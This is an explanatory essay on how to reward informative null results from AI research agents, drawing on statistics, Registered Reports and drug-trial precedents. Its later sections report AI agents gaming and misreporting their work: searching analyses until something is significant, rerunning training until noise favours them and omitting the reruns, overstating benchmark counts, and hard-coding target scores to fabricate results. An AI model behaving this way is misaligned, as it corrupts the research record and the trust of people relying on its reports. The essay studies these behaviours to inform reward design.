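# How to Reward Null Results Without Rewarding Careless Experiments: Power, Manipulation Checks and Positive Controls for AI Research Agents

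## What is a null result, and why reward one?

A null result is the outcome of a study that looked for an effect and did not detect it. A trial of a sleeping pill has a null result if the patients who took the pill slept no longer than those who took a placebo, or if the difference was so small that luck could explain it. Such results are useful because they show other researchers which ideas to drop, and because anyone who averages the evidence on a question without them will overestimate the effect. But scientific journals have long preferred studies that find something, and because careers depend on publication, this preference has affected how scientists run and report their work. Developers of AI systems that do research now face a similar problem, because they train these systems with rewards and have to decide whether a reward should depend on what an experiment finds.

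### Three causes of a null result

Suppose a language model answers 70% of the questions in some question set correctly. A researcher predicts that a new training method, B, will raise accuracy to 75%. She trains one model the old way and one with method B, tests both, and finds no significant difference between their scores. By convention, a difference is significant if luck alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

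Method B may do nothing. Or it may work as predicted, and the researcher may have asked too few questions to see it. If each model answers its own random set of 100 questions, luck typically shifts the gap between the two scores by about six percentage points, which is more than the gain she is looking for. The experiment may also be broken. A wrong file path could load the old model twice, so that the study compares that model with itself, or the marking script could reject correct answers because of their formatting. Asking ten thousand questions would not fix either fault. It would only make the estimate from the broken experiment more precise.

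A null result that comes from too little data or a broken experiment takes little effort to produce and provides little evidence for or against the hypothesis.

Statisticians have names for the errors involved. A false positive occurs when a study reports an effect that does not exist, a false negative when it misses one that does. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. The comparison with 100 questions per model has very low power: it would detect a true gain of five points only about one time in eight. Suppose the researcher began by thinking it equally likely that B brings the five-point gain and that it does nothing. After a null result from this study she should lower her estimate that B works from 50% to about 48%, since the study was likely to end that way in either case. Had she used enough questions to reach a power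 of 90%, the same null result should have taken her estimate to just under 10%. (Both figures assume that nothing in the experiment was broken.)

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise states that a negative result is interpretable only if the experiment was sensitive and sound enough to detect the predicted effect, and that a non-significant difference is not evidence that two things are equal. Even a good null result that makes a five-point gain implausible may not rule out a gain of half a point.

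### Publication bias and what it does to research

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results, those that support the hypothesis under test, to be published more often than null or negative ones. Antidepressant trials are a well-known example. According to figures from De Vries and colleagues, cited in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of the positive trials were published, compared with 48% of the negative ones. If half of all trials had been positive, a doctor reading the published ones would have found about two successes for every failure.

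The bias also changes what researchers do before they submit anything. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, describe a "results paradox". Scientists learn that they must not push their results in any direction, but then learn from journals, funders and hiring committees that they need a steady supply of clear positive findings to succeed. Some respond by rewriting their hypothesis after seeing the results so that it "predicts" them. Others report only the analyses that make the best story, or run many small studies and publish the most persuasive ones.

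Selective analysis of this kind works because the chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose method B is useless, and the researcher compares the models separately on twenty groups of questions, such as history, chemistry and law. Each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the law comparison is significant, she can write a paper claiming that method B improves legal reasoning without making up any data.

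AI systems search in the same way when asked for a finding. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading AI agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis fixed in advance would have produced a significant result about 5% of the time. The agents reported one in 54% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. Because the request pressed the agents for a positive result, these rates show how readily they respond to pressure, not how they behave without it. A reward for positive results would apply that pressure all the time.

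Overclaiming can also happen after the analysis, when someone interprets the results. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the default prompt with a confirmatory one, which pushed towards support for the hypothesis. With the new prompt, one agent's verdicts of "supported" rose from 2 runs in 20 to 18 in 20, but the share of its estimates that were significant in the predicted direction rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. The agent had mostly left the estimates alone and relaxed its rule for what counted as support. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, saw a cruder approach when two agents had to invent a training technique that beat a baseline, a task close to the example of method B. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their techniques look better. One mentioned the reruns only in passing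 in its write-up, and the other left them out.

Missing null results may also affect AI systems through their training text. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 language models propose hypotheses for research puzzles taken from recent preprints. The human authors had predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias in the training text as one possible explanation, but they did not test it directly. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, similarly complain that models never see the record of what failed. They cite a 2016 chemistry study that suggests such a record is useful. In that study, a machine learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose conditions for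 making new compounds better than experienced chemists did.

### Registered Reports

A Registered Report is an article whose plan the journal reviews and accepts before anyone knows the results. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested in 1966 that journals might judge research by its procedures alone, and two psychology journals independently proposed a working version in 2012. More than 300 journals now offer the format, according to the Center for Open Science's guide, *Registered Reports*.

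The process has two stages. At Stage 1 the researcher submits her question, hypothesis, methods and planned analysis. For method B she would state how she will train both models, which questions she will use and how many, which statistical test she will run, and what outcome will count as support. Because the study has not been run yet, reviewers can still ask for changes to the plan. If the plan satisfies them, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as she follows the plan and the study meets certain quality conditions.

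She then runs the experiment and returns at Stage 2 with the approved plan, the results and a discussion. The reviewers check whether she kept to the plan and whether her conclusions follow from the evidence. As Chambers and Tzavella explain, they may not reopen the argument about the methods, and the editor may not reject the paper because the result is disappointing. She may report unplanned analyses if she labels them separately, so the finding about legal reasoning could still appear, but as an exploratory result that someone else ought to test.

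The format goes further than ordinary preregistration, in which a researcher deposits a time-stamped plan in a public archive. Nobody has to review that plan, and no journal commits to publishing the results. Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Practical routes to preregistration*, warn against treating preregistration as a sign of quality, since people can preregister poor studies too.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers that tested hypotheses. They looked at the first hypothesis in each. It found support in 96% of the standard papers and in 44% of the Registered Reports, so the share without support was 4% in one group and 56% in the other. (Some later accounts give a different number: Norris, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Open Science in health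 psychology and behavioral medicine*, put the share of null results in Registered Reports at 66%.)

A rate of 96% is hard to reach without selection. Even if all 152 hypotheses had been true and every study had had 90% power, only about 90% of the results should have been positive. Scheel and colleagues think Registered Reports plausibly reduce publication bias, the excess of false positives, or both. Chambers and Tzavella add that authors who are promised publication may test riskier ideas, and that the format may attract people who were already careful. *Preregistration in practice* cites two other comparisons in psychology that found smaller gaps, with positive rates of 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. Both grouped Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies, whose authors had no promise of publication. The gap is in the same direction in every comparison, so it seems safe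 to conclude that many null results existed that the standard literature did not show. Counting positive and negative results doesn't show how many of the 56% were informative.

### Research agents and result-blind reward

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up experiments with little human help. It is typically a language model that can write and run code on a computer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents an agent called The AI Scientist, which comes up with ideas, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. Specialised systems are no longer necessary for this work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes general-purpose coding agents going through the whole cycle with only light guidance.

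Most agents in daily use have a narrower job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI said in November that its agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. A developer might give such a system a task like testing method B.

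Developers train these agents partly through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, used this method on an agent called Faraday, which had to reproduce figures from published papers without seeing them. A second AI system inspected each attempt, including the code, and scored it from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria, and the researchers averaged the scores. Two criteria depend on the experiment's outcome: how closely the new figure matches the original and how well it supports the paper's claim. The other three assess whether the agent ran the experiment the paper describes, used its computing budget well and acted honestly.

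Scoring the outcome makes sense for replication, where the result can be compared with a published figure. Method B has no such figure because nobody knows the answer yet. Falck and colleagues think it is hard, if not impossible, to specify a well-defined reward for research in general.

Suppose a developer rewards discoveries, giving the agent 1 point when it shows that method B helps and 0 when it does not. If B is again useless, an agent that runs a single planned test earns the point 5% of the time, by luck. An agent that searches through twenty groups of questions earns it about 64% of the time. Unless the scoring procedure can detect the search, training will favour searching over running one planned test, for the same reason that journals have favoured it in people.

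A result-blind reward removes this advantage because it does not depend on whether the experiment supported the hypothesis, so "method B helps" and "no difference found" earn the same. In-principle acceptance does this for human researchers, with publication as the reward, but only for studies that follow their plan and meet the quality conditions. Without similar conditions, the agent would get the full reward for a comparison on 100 questions, or for one in which the script loaded the old model twice. Both experiments can find no significant difference, as can a careful experiment on a method that does nothing. The developer therefore needs a way to reward informative null results but not uninformative ones, without going back to rewarding positive results.

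## Why would guaranteed reward lead to careless experiments?

Paying for every completed study, whatever it finds, removes the reason to bend results. It may also remove the reason to take trouble over them. The argument for this worry has four premises:

1. Every completed study earns the same reward, R.
2. Care is costly. It takes time, money or computing power.
3. Whoever pays the reward can see that a study is complete, but not how much care went into it.
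4. The researcher does whatever leaves her with the most reward after costs.

If a study costs c, the researcher ends up with R − c. Since R is fixed, she does best by running the lowest-cost study that still counts as complete. For method B, that could mean running the comparison on 100 questions per model.

Rewarding discoveries can instead favor the careful study. Suppose again that B is equally likely to bring the five-point gain or to do nothing, and that a discovery earns a reward of 1 point. A careful study with 90% power uses resources worth 0.2 reward points, and the study with 100 questions uses 0.02. The careful study finds a significant difference about 48% of the time, counting false positives, and the 100-question study about 9% of the time. After subtracting the resources used, the careful study is worth 0.28 points on average and the 100-question study 0.07. Under a result-blind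 reward of 1 point, the careful study is worth 0.80 and the 100-question study 0.98, so the smaller study becomes the better choice.

A reward for discoveries therefore encourages researchers to build experiments that can detect something. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration shares with its European and Japanese counterparts, makes a similar point about drug trials. Most mistakes in a placebo-controlled trial make it harder to show that the drug works, so the trial has "built-in incentives for trial excellence". But this benefit depends on the researcher sticking to one planned test. The search through twenty groups of questions succeeds more often than the careful study, even if B is useless.

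A program doesn't get tired or want to go home, so it is less obvious why it would avoid careful work. Some developers subtract points for time or computing power. Others may give the agent a fixed budget and reward it for each study. Once both models exist, a comparison with 90% power takes about 1,700 questions per model. With the same budget, the agent could run 17 comparisons with 100 questions each and collect 17 rewards. Even if using resources carries no penalty, a longer experiment has more steps at which it can crash or run out of time, and an unfinished study gets no reward. If care had no disadvantage for the agent, a guaranteed reward would still give it no reason to prefer a careful study to a careless one, so it would probably keep whatever habits it had before.

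An agent can learn careless methods without understanding why they score well. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a 2016 model by Smaldino and McElreath in which selection for publications spreads weaker research methods without deliberate misconduct by anyone. Reinforcement learning can do the same. The paper also cites a 1991 result by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom that if an employer rewards tasks that are easy to measure, workers shift effort away from those that are not. It is much easier to measure whether an agent has handed in a report than whether it checked its file paths.

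### The objection to Registered Reports

Critics raised this worry about human scientists soon after Registered Reports appeared. *Instead of "playing the game" it is time to change the rules* (Chambers, Feredoes and colleagues, 2014) introduced the format at the journal *AIMS Neuroscience* and answered 25 questions and concerns about it. The tenth was that researchers might not "bother running their experiments carefully" if publication was guaranteed, and that the format could therefore encourage false negatives from sloppy work.

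They reply that the criticism holds only if scientists care solely about publishing, and not about making true discoveries or building a coherent body of findings over several papers. They are "more optimistic" about scientists than that. They also point out that carelessness would ruin the study's outcome-neutral tests, which are quality tests fixed in advance whose results do not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. A study that fails a critical outcome-neutral test is not published, even though it was accepted at Stage 1.

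The appeal to motives is plausible for people, although Chambers and colleagues offer no evidence for it. A scientist who publishes a careless null result may waste the next two years building on it, or watch a colleague show that it was wrong. An agent in training usually faces neither risk. It attempts a task, receives a score, and starts the next attempt with no stake in the last one. It may have picked up careful habits from text written by careful people, and a developer can score honesty directly, as Falck and colleagues did with Faraday. These things could help. But if a careful habit lowers the agent's reward, training will tend to wear it away, and it would be unwise to rely on the habit surviving. (How carefully current agents work is a question for experiments on agents, and the incentive argument can't settle it.)

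The point about quality tests applies much better to agents, because it doesn't depend on motives. It contradicts the first premise, since even a scientist who cared only about publishing would have to take enough care to pass the tests. The same would hold for an agent, provided that the tests catch the faults that matter and the agent can't fake them. The agent has no reason to take more care than it needs to pass. It also loses nothing by learning to print "test passed" unless someone notices, while a scientist who invents a test result commits fraud and may lose her career.

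### Trials that succeed by finding no difference

Medicine offers a test of this worry because researchers there sometimes hope to find little or no difference between treatments. A non-inferiority trial compares a new drug with an established one, aiming to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a set amount, called the margin. Such trials make sense when the new drug has some other advantage, such as fewer side effects, or when an effective drug already exists and giving seriously ill patients a placebo would be unethical. The researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, and the trial succeeds if even the worst result for the new drug in that range is within the margin.

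In *Through the looking glass*, Schumi and Wittes (2011) write that sloppiness generally hurts investigators trying to show that a drug is better, while non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". They imagine a trial in which the randomisation goes so wrong that half the patients in each group get the new drug and half get the old one. The two groups will do about equally well however bad the new drug is, and the investigators will very probably conclude that it is non-inferior. The script that loads the old model twice has the same effect on the study of method B.

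Smaller faults, such as patients missing doses or switching to the other treatment, have the same effect to a smaller degree. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials*, simulated a trial with 505 patients in each group and a margin of ten percentage points. If everyone takes the assigned treatment, a new treatment that is ten points worse has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the old treatment fails in 40% of patients and the new one in 50%, but one patient in ten in each group takes the other group's treatment, the failure rates become 41% and 49%, and the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. In the simulations, switching at this rate raised the chance of wrongly passing the new treatment to as much as 10%.

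In a companion article, *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) point out that if patients give up the new drug and take nothing instead, their group does worse and the trial is less likely to succeed. But most of the patterns of non-adherence they studied made success more likely when researchers analysed patients by the treatment assigned to them. They also warn that these errors can accumulate through "biocreep", in which a slightly worse drug passes and becomes the standard for testing the next one, which may be slightly worse again.

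Inaccurate measurement can do even more damage. In *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*, Grint, White and colleagues (2026) simulated trials of a new tuberculosis vaccine for infants. They set the risk of infection 25% higher with the new vaccine than with the old one, just high enough to make the new vaccine unacceptable. When the test for infection was perfect, about 2.5% of the trials wrongly found the new vaccine acceptable. That rose to between 28% and 97%, depending on how common infection was, when the test was right for 95% of infected children and 95% of uninfected children.

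The worst case was the one with the rarest infections. Only 2% of the children given the old vaccine and 2.5% of those given the new one became infected. But the test also wrongly flagged 5% of the uninfected children in both groups, so the trial recorded infection rates of about 6.8% and 7.3%. A 25% increase in risk looked like an increase of about 7%. These simulated trials had 32,000 participants, so the problem was not a lack of data.

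Measurement error can also add noise without shrinking the difference between treatments. *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* describes a simulation that added random scatter to patients' haemoglobin readings. The average estimate of the treatment's effect did not change, but individual estimates varied more, so a trial looking for a difference would miss it more often. In a non-inferiority trial, such scatter hurts the careless investigator because it widens the confidence interval, and a wide interval is likely to extend past the margin. The FDA makes this point in its 2001 guideline and adds that sponsors therefore have a strong reason to avoid poor measurement technique. Non-inferiority trials thus reward carelessness that shrinks differences, but not carelessness that only adds noise.

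A flat reward for any completed study is more lenient than either kind of trial:

| Fault | Trial seeking a difference | Non-inferiority trial | Flat reward for any completed study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks a real difference (missed doses, wrong model loaded) | Less likely to succeed | More likely to succeed | Same reward |
| Adds noise (few patients, few questions) | Less likely to succeed | Less likely to succeed | Same reward |

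Suppose the two models in the 100-question comparison get exactly the same score. The confidence interval then runs from about 13 points worse to 13 points better. A rule that rewarded a null result only if the interval excluded a five-point gain would not reward this one. But it would reward a comparison of the old model with itself on ten thousand questions, because that interval extends only about 1.3 points either side of zero. Requiring precision therefore screens out studies that are too small but can still reward broken ones.

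### Assay sensitivity and the third group

The broken study lacks what regulators call assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial that finds a difference has shown that it has this ability, but a finding of no difference doesn't show this, whether in a successful non-inferiority trial or an ordinary trial in which the new drug fails to beat a placebo.

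Since 1985, US regulations have required a company that wants to show two drugs are similar to assess in its report whether the study could have detected a difference, because similar results may mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) says to consider whether earlier trials regularly showed that the old drug beats a placebo, whether the new trial resembles them closely enough, and whether it was done well. Its list of bad practice includes loosely applied entry criteria, poor compliance, errors in delivering the assigned treatment and patients lost to follow-up. The FDA warns that researchers usually cannot adjust for poor quality afterwards.

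A good record in earlier trials isn't always available. For depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain, even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. If a new antidepressant does as well as an old one in such a trial, nobody can tell whether the old one worked in that trial. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft open for comment until May 2026, advises against non-inferiority trials without a placebo group in these fields. It also says researchers should state in the protocol, before the trial, how they will assess assay sensitivity.

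The most direct way to check whether an experiment can detect a real effect is to add a third group. In a painkiller trial, for example, some patients might receive the new drug, some an old drug that is known to work, and some a placebo. If the old drug relieves pain in 50% of its group and the placebo in 30%, the trial has detected a real effect. If the new drug then relieves pain in only 30%, that is an informative null result. But if all three groups come out at 40%, the trial has missed an effect that exists, so its failure to find one for the new drug is very weak evidence that the drug doesn't work. For method B, the third group would be a model already known to answer more questions correctly than the old one.

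A third group has limits. The European Medicines Agency calls the design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify, since some patients must go without a treatment that works. This objection does not apply to language models taking a test, where the extra group only requires more computing time. The design can also miss a fault. If the pharmacy sends the wrong pills to the new drug's group alone, the old drug will still beat the placebo, and the new drug will look useless in a trial that seems sound. The researcher needs separate evidence that the patients received the new drug.

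Non-inferiority trials are a precedent for only part of this worry. The simulations show that carelessness can produce the result a researcher wants, but not that researchers become careless because of it. The FDA's 2001 guideline says only that there "may be a much weaker stimulus" to ensure some kinds of quality, and notes that sponsors intend to run good trials. Schumi and Wittes do not count careless trials either. The incentive is also different. A non-inferiority trial succeeds only when it finds no important difference, so the sponsor gains from obscuring one. A result-blind reward is the same whether or not the experiment finds a difference, so an agent would gain nothing from breaking its experiment on purpose, but it would also gain nothing from finding out that the experiment was broken.

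### An accounting conference with guaranteed publication

A small study from accounting provides evidence of how researchers behave when they are promised publication. The *Journal of Accounting Research* devoted a conference issue to Registered Reports. Researchers submitted 71 proposals to gather and analyse data, and the editors granted eight of them in-principle acceptance after at least two rounds of revision. For *No System Is Perfect*, Bloomfield, Rennekamp and Steenhoven (2018) read the finished papers and surveyed the authors, reviewers and other conference attendees. They also received nearly 300 responses from accounting researchers who had published in the traditional way.

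In Bloomfield and colleagues' reading, researchers who wrote registered papers put more work into planning and data gathering than is typical in the field. They proposed larger samples, collected more intricate data by hand and attempted more difficult experiments. But they did less once the results were in. In the traditional process, researchers continue at this stage to gather data, refine their measures, try further analyses and rewrite. Those with registered papers could have done some of this too, but had little incentive because the editors had already accepted their papers. Bloomfield and colleagues judged that most of the papers could have been more thorough and better focused.

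The first finding contradicts the simple form of the worry. A guarantee of publication did not lead to minimal studies, because researchers needed an ambitious proposal to get it, and nearly nine in ten proposals failed. Those who got the guarantee still gathered the data, because publication depended on it, but they dropped work that the guarantee did not cover. This fits the incentive argument well if the argument is that a guarantee weakens the reason to do whatever it does not depend on.

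The size of the loss is harder to judge. Some of the missing work was the kind that Registered Reports exist to prevent, such as picking the subsample with the strongest result. The papers reported weaker results than usual, and Bloomfield and colleagues think this is partly because authors did not select which results to report. But the surveyed researchers thought that freedom to make changes after seeing the results improved papers on the whole. They worried most about authors choosing which measures and analyses to report, and saw much benefit and little harm in gathering more data. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that registration usefully complements the traditional process but probably can't adequately replace it.

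Eight papers from one field are thin evidence, and the editors had selected them for their ambition. The study also compared finished papers, so it could not detect carelessness that a paper would hide, such as entering data without checking it. Still, the drop in later work is a bad sign for research agents. When an experiment on method B finds no difference, a good researcher looks for a reason by opening the logs, reading some of the answers and checking which models the script loaded. This work comes after the result is known, and an agent with a flat reward gets nothing extra for doing it. A reward for discoveries would at least make the agent look for faults that hide an effect, though not for faults that create a false one.

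### What the formal models require

Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades under the name "hidden action", where one party pays another for work but can observe only what the work produces. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) applies the idea to researchers, who choose how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt. If the scientific community could observe effort, it would do best to give the same reward to everyone who made the agreed effort, whatever the result, because a researcher who did the work and found nothing would just have been unlucky. This is true even if the community cannot observe risk.

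Their numerical example shows what happens when effort is hidden. A researcher who works at full effort on the best kind of project produces science worth 0.25 on average. She values pay at its square root, so each extra unit matters less to her the more she has, and full effort subtracts 0.1 from that value. If the community can see her effort, it pays her a flat 0.25, and she comes out with √0.25 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it pays the same flat amount but can't see her effort, she could do nothing and come out with √0.25 = 0.5. If everyone did this, there would soon be no science to pay for. To prevent this, the community has to pay more for publishable results than for failures, which makes researchers more cautious. The best arrangement for them in the example yields science worth about 0.203, roughly a fifth less than the maximum.

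The model does not fit research agents exactly. It treats failed projects as worthless, whereas a good null result on method B is useful. It also justifies flat pay partly by people's need for a secure income, which agents don't have. For agents, the reason for flat pay is to encourage honest reporting. But in both cases, paying the same for every result works if the payer can observe effort and otherwise encourages idleness.

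Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, reach a related condition from the journal's side. In their model, publishing a result uses up readers' attention, so a journal that accepts papers on their design alone wastes attention on results that change nobody's mind. They suggest putting unsurprising results in a separate registry and rewarding researchers for those too. Suppose an experiment costs its author half of what a publication is worth to her, and has a 20% chance of a result surprising enough for the journal. Without a registry she expects 0.2 and pays 0.5, so she does not run it. If the registry gives her 0.375 for an unsurprising result, she expects 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5 and breaks even. A more expensive experiment needs a larger registry reward. (Care is not always worth its price, however. In another part of the model, the journal does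 better to encourage a cheaper and less accurate design when the accurate one costs researchers too much.)

This scheme assumes that the journal can verify which experiment the researcher ran. Otherwise she could claim the reward for 1,700 questions after asking 100. Gross and Bergstrom assume that academic science cannot observe effort well, because the community is too scattered to watch its members and a CV lists only what they produced. The developer of a research agent can observe more because it can record every command the agent runs and every file it opens. A complete record would show that the script loaded a model twice, but a person or program would still have to notice that it was the same model.

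## Do AI research agents already run weak experiments?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that AI agents often run experiments too limited to support their conclusions. The same studies give mixed evidence on whether graders reward such experiments, and they do not test whether a result-blind reward causes agents to run them. A grader that rewards honest null results could contribute to the problem, but an agent could run weak experiments under any reward because of its habits, instructions or budget.

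### ResearchArena

The most detailed count comes from ResearchArena, a test that researchers at Cornell University describe in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They gave 13 computer science topics, such as computer vision and operating system design, to three commercial agents: Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running Moonshot AI's K2.5. For each topic, an agent had to think of an idea, plan and run the experiments, write a paper and revise its own work. Each agent attempted every topic three times, which produced 117 papers at about $9 each.

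Two of the researchers then read each paper along with its code and results. They called a paper underpowered if its experiments were too limited, for example if it used only one small dataset or one model size where readers would expect several. They also counted papers that ran a comparison only once when its outcome depended partly on chance, and papers presented as pilot or feasibility studies with limited evidence. By this definition, 49.6% of the papers were underpowered.

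| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered | 25.6% | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Paper does not match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments depart from the plan or the paper | 17.9% | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Hours spent per paper | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

The researchers used "underpowered" more loosely than statisticians do, since they did not calculate any study's chance of detecting an effect. An agent that tested method B by asking each model 100 questions from each of three question sets might avoid the label because it used three datasets. Yet even if the agent pooled all 300 questions, it would detect a true five-point gain only about 28% of the time. An experiment with ten thousand questions but only one training run for each method could be labeled underpowered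 despite its precise scores. That would be somewhat justified, since another training run might give a different result.

The 49.6% is also not a rate of uninformative null results, because the researchers do not report how many of the underpowered papers reported null results, and some presumably claimed a success on weak evidence. They did not inspect human papers in the same way either, so the figure can't show that agents are worse than people in this respect.

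Codex invented the least, partly because it attempted the least. It planned about half as many experiments per paper as Claude Code and often described the outcome as a pilot. In one paper, it tested whether a certain adjustment helps an image-recognition model handle corrupted pictures. The title included the phrase "controlled negative result", but Codex had tested one model on one standard collection of small images, which the researchers thought too narrow to support a broad conclusion.

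Claude Code tried more and sometimes overstated what it had done. In its paper on compilers, it reported tests on 87 benchmarks, but the files supported only 20. Kimi Code went further, in one case writing target scores into the code and sampling numbers around them to produce its "results".

Comparing Codex with Claude Code suggests a trade-off between thin evidence and invented evidence. But Kimi Code was worst on both, so an agent that does worse on one doesn't necessarily do better on the other. A narrow experiment that is accurately labeled is much less harmful than a fabricated one, because a reader can see how little it proves.

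Some of the weakness may come from the instructions. The guidelines told agents to design experiments that could fail and to report negative results honestly, which is good advice. They also told agents whose plans would take too long to use fewer datasets, smaller models and fewer repetitions. An agent that followed the last instruction could produce the kind of paper that the researchers called underpowered.

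Better hardware brought no consistent improvement. The researchers had Codex repeat the eight topics that need GPUs, using NVIDIA H100s instead of the less powerful A6000 and a matching budget. The average score from AI reviewers who could see the code and logs went from 4.50 to 4.26 out of 10. Scores rose in three topics, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The researchers conclude that Codex was limited by its experiment design, not its computing power. That seems reasonable for Codex, but they did not rerun the other two agents or report whether fewer of the new papers were underpowered.

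### Shadow evaluations

A small experiment is partly excusable when an agent has only a few hours and one graphics processor. That excuse mostly doesn't apply in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In what they call a shadow evaluation, the researchers gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

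They did this with two questions. One was about the structure of the personas, or characters, that language models adopt, and how far these can be controlled. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the tables of data given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for. In both cases the agent was Anthropic's Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use a computer. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a separate allowance for experiments.

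The agents searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Humans helped only with matters such as a bug in OpenClaw and a request for clearer writing. But the graders rejected both papers without hesitation, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The detector study shows how an agent can reach a weak null result without inventing anything. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first fourteen hours, using real datasets that it had altered artificially. With about 110 hours left before the original deadline, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about that negative result, without testing any of the six properly or looking for a seventh. Rejecting six approaches after weak tests does not show that every approach would fail.

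Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had already made much the same criticism, pointing out that a null result for six hand-designed statistics does not establish that there is nothing to find. The agent generally responded to such reviews by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, although it finished with 59% of its $3,000 unspent and could have afforded a better experiment.

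Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using Codex in place of OpenClaw. This agent managed its money differently but no better. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and began to scale up a candidate only after most of the money was gone. Its experiments were again underpowered. However, it did register its hypotheses, find a dataset in which the change had occurred naturally, and report a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one.

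Two research questions are a small sample. The grades could also be somewhat harsh, because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The logs are harder to dismiss, since they record when each agent dropped an idea and how much money it had left. But the task may be partly to blame, because it required a paper and offered no option to say that the question remained open. That requirement may have led agents to present an unresolved question as a negative result, as a person on a deadline might.

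### Do graders reward weak null results?

When an AI reviewer sees only the manuscript, Claude Code's papers look about as good as human submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. In ResearchArena, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human ICLR submissions would average 5.42 on the same scale.

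But the Stanford reviewer barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers scored the accepted ICLR papers in the sample 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, while the gap in the Stanford reviewer's scores was 0.25. When the three agents reviewed the papers with access to the code and logs, the average score fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points, depending on which agent had written the papers. The Cornell researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top venue.

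*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* also notes that both kinds of AI review credited papers for being honest about negative results, which it says human reviewers would not count as a strength. This is the most direct evidence that graders may favor weak null results, but the paper does not report how often the reviewers gave such credit or how many points it was worth. The reviewing agents that could see the code had also been told that negative results with honest analysis "CAN be significant", so they may have been following instructions.

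The published scores allow a rough check of whether calling a result negative earns extra points. Nine of the 117 titles contain the word "negative". Claude Code wrote three of these papers, and the Stanford reviewer gave them an average of 5.97, about half a point above Claude Code's usual score. Codex wrote five, which averaged 4.94 against its usual 4.93, and Kimi Code wrote the other one. The label doesn't reliably raise scores, if it raises them at all. Nine papers are too few to say more, and plenty of papers with null results will not have the word in their titles.

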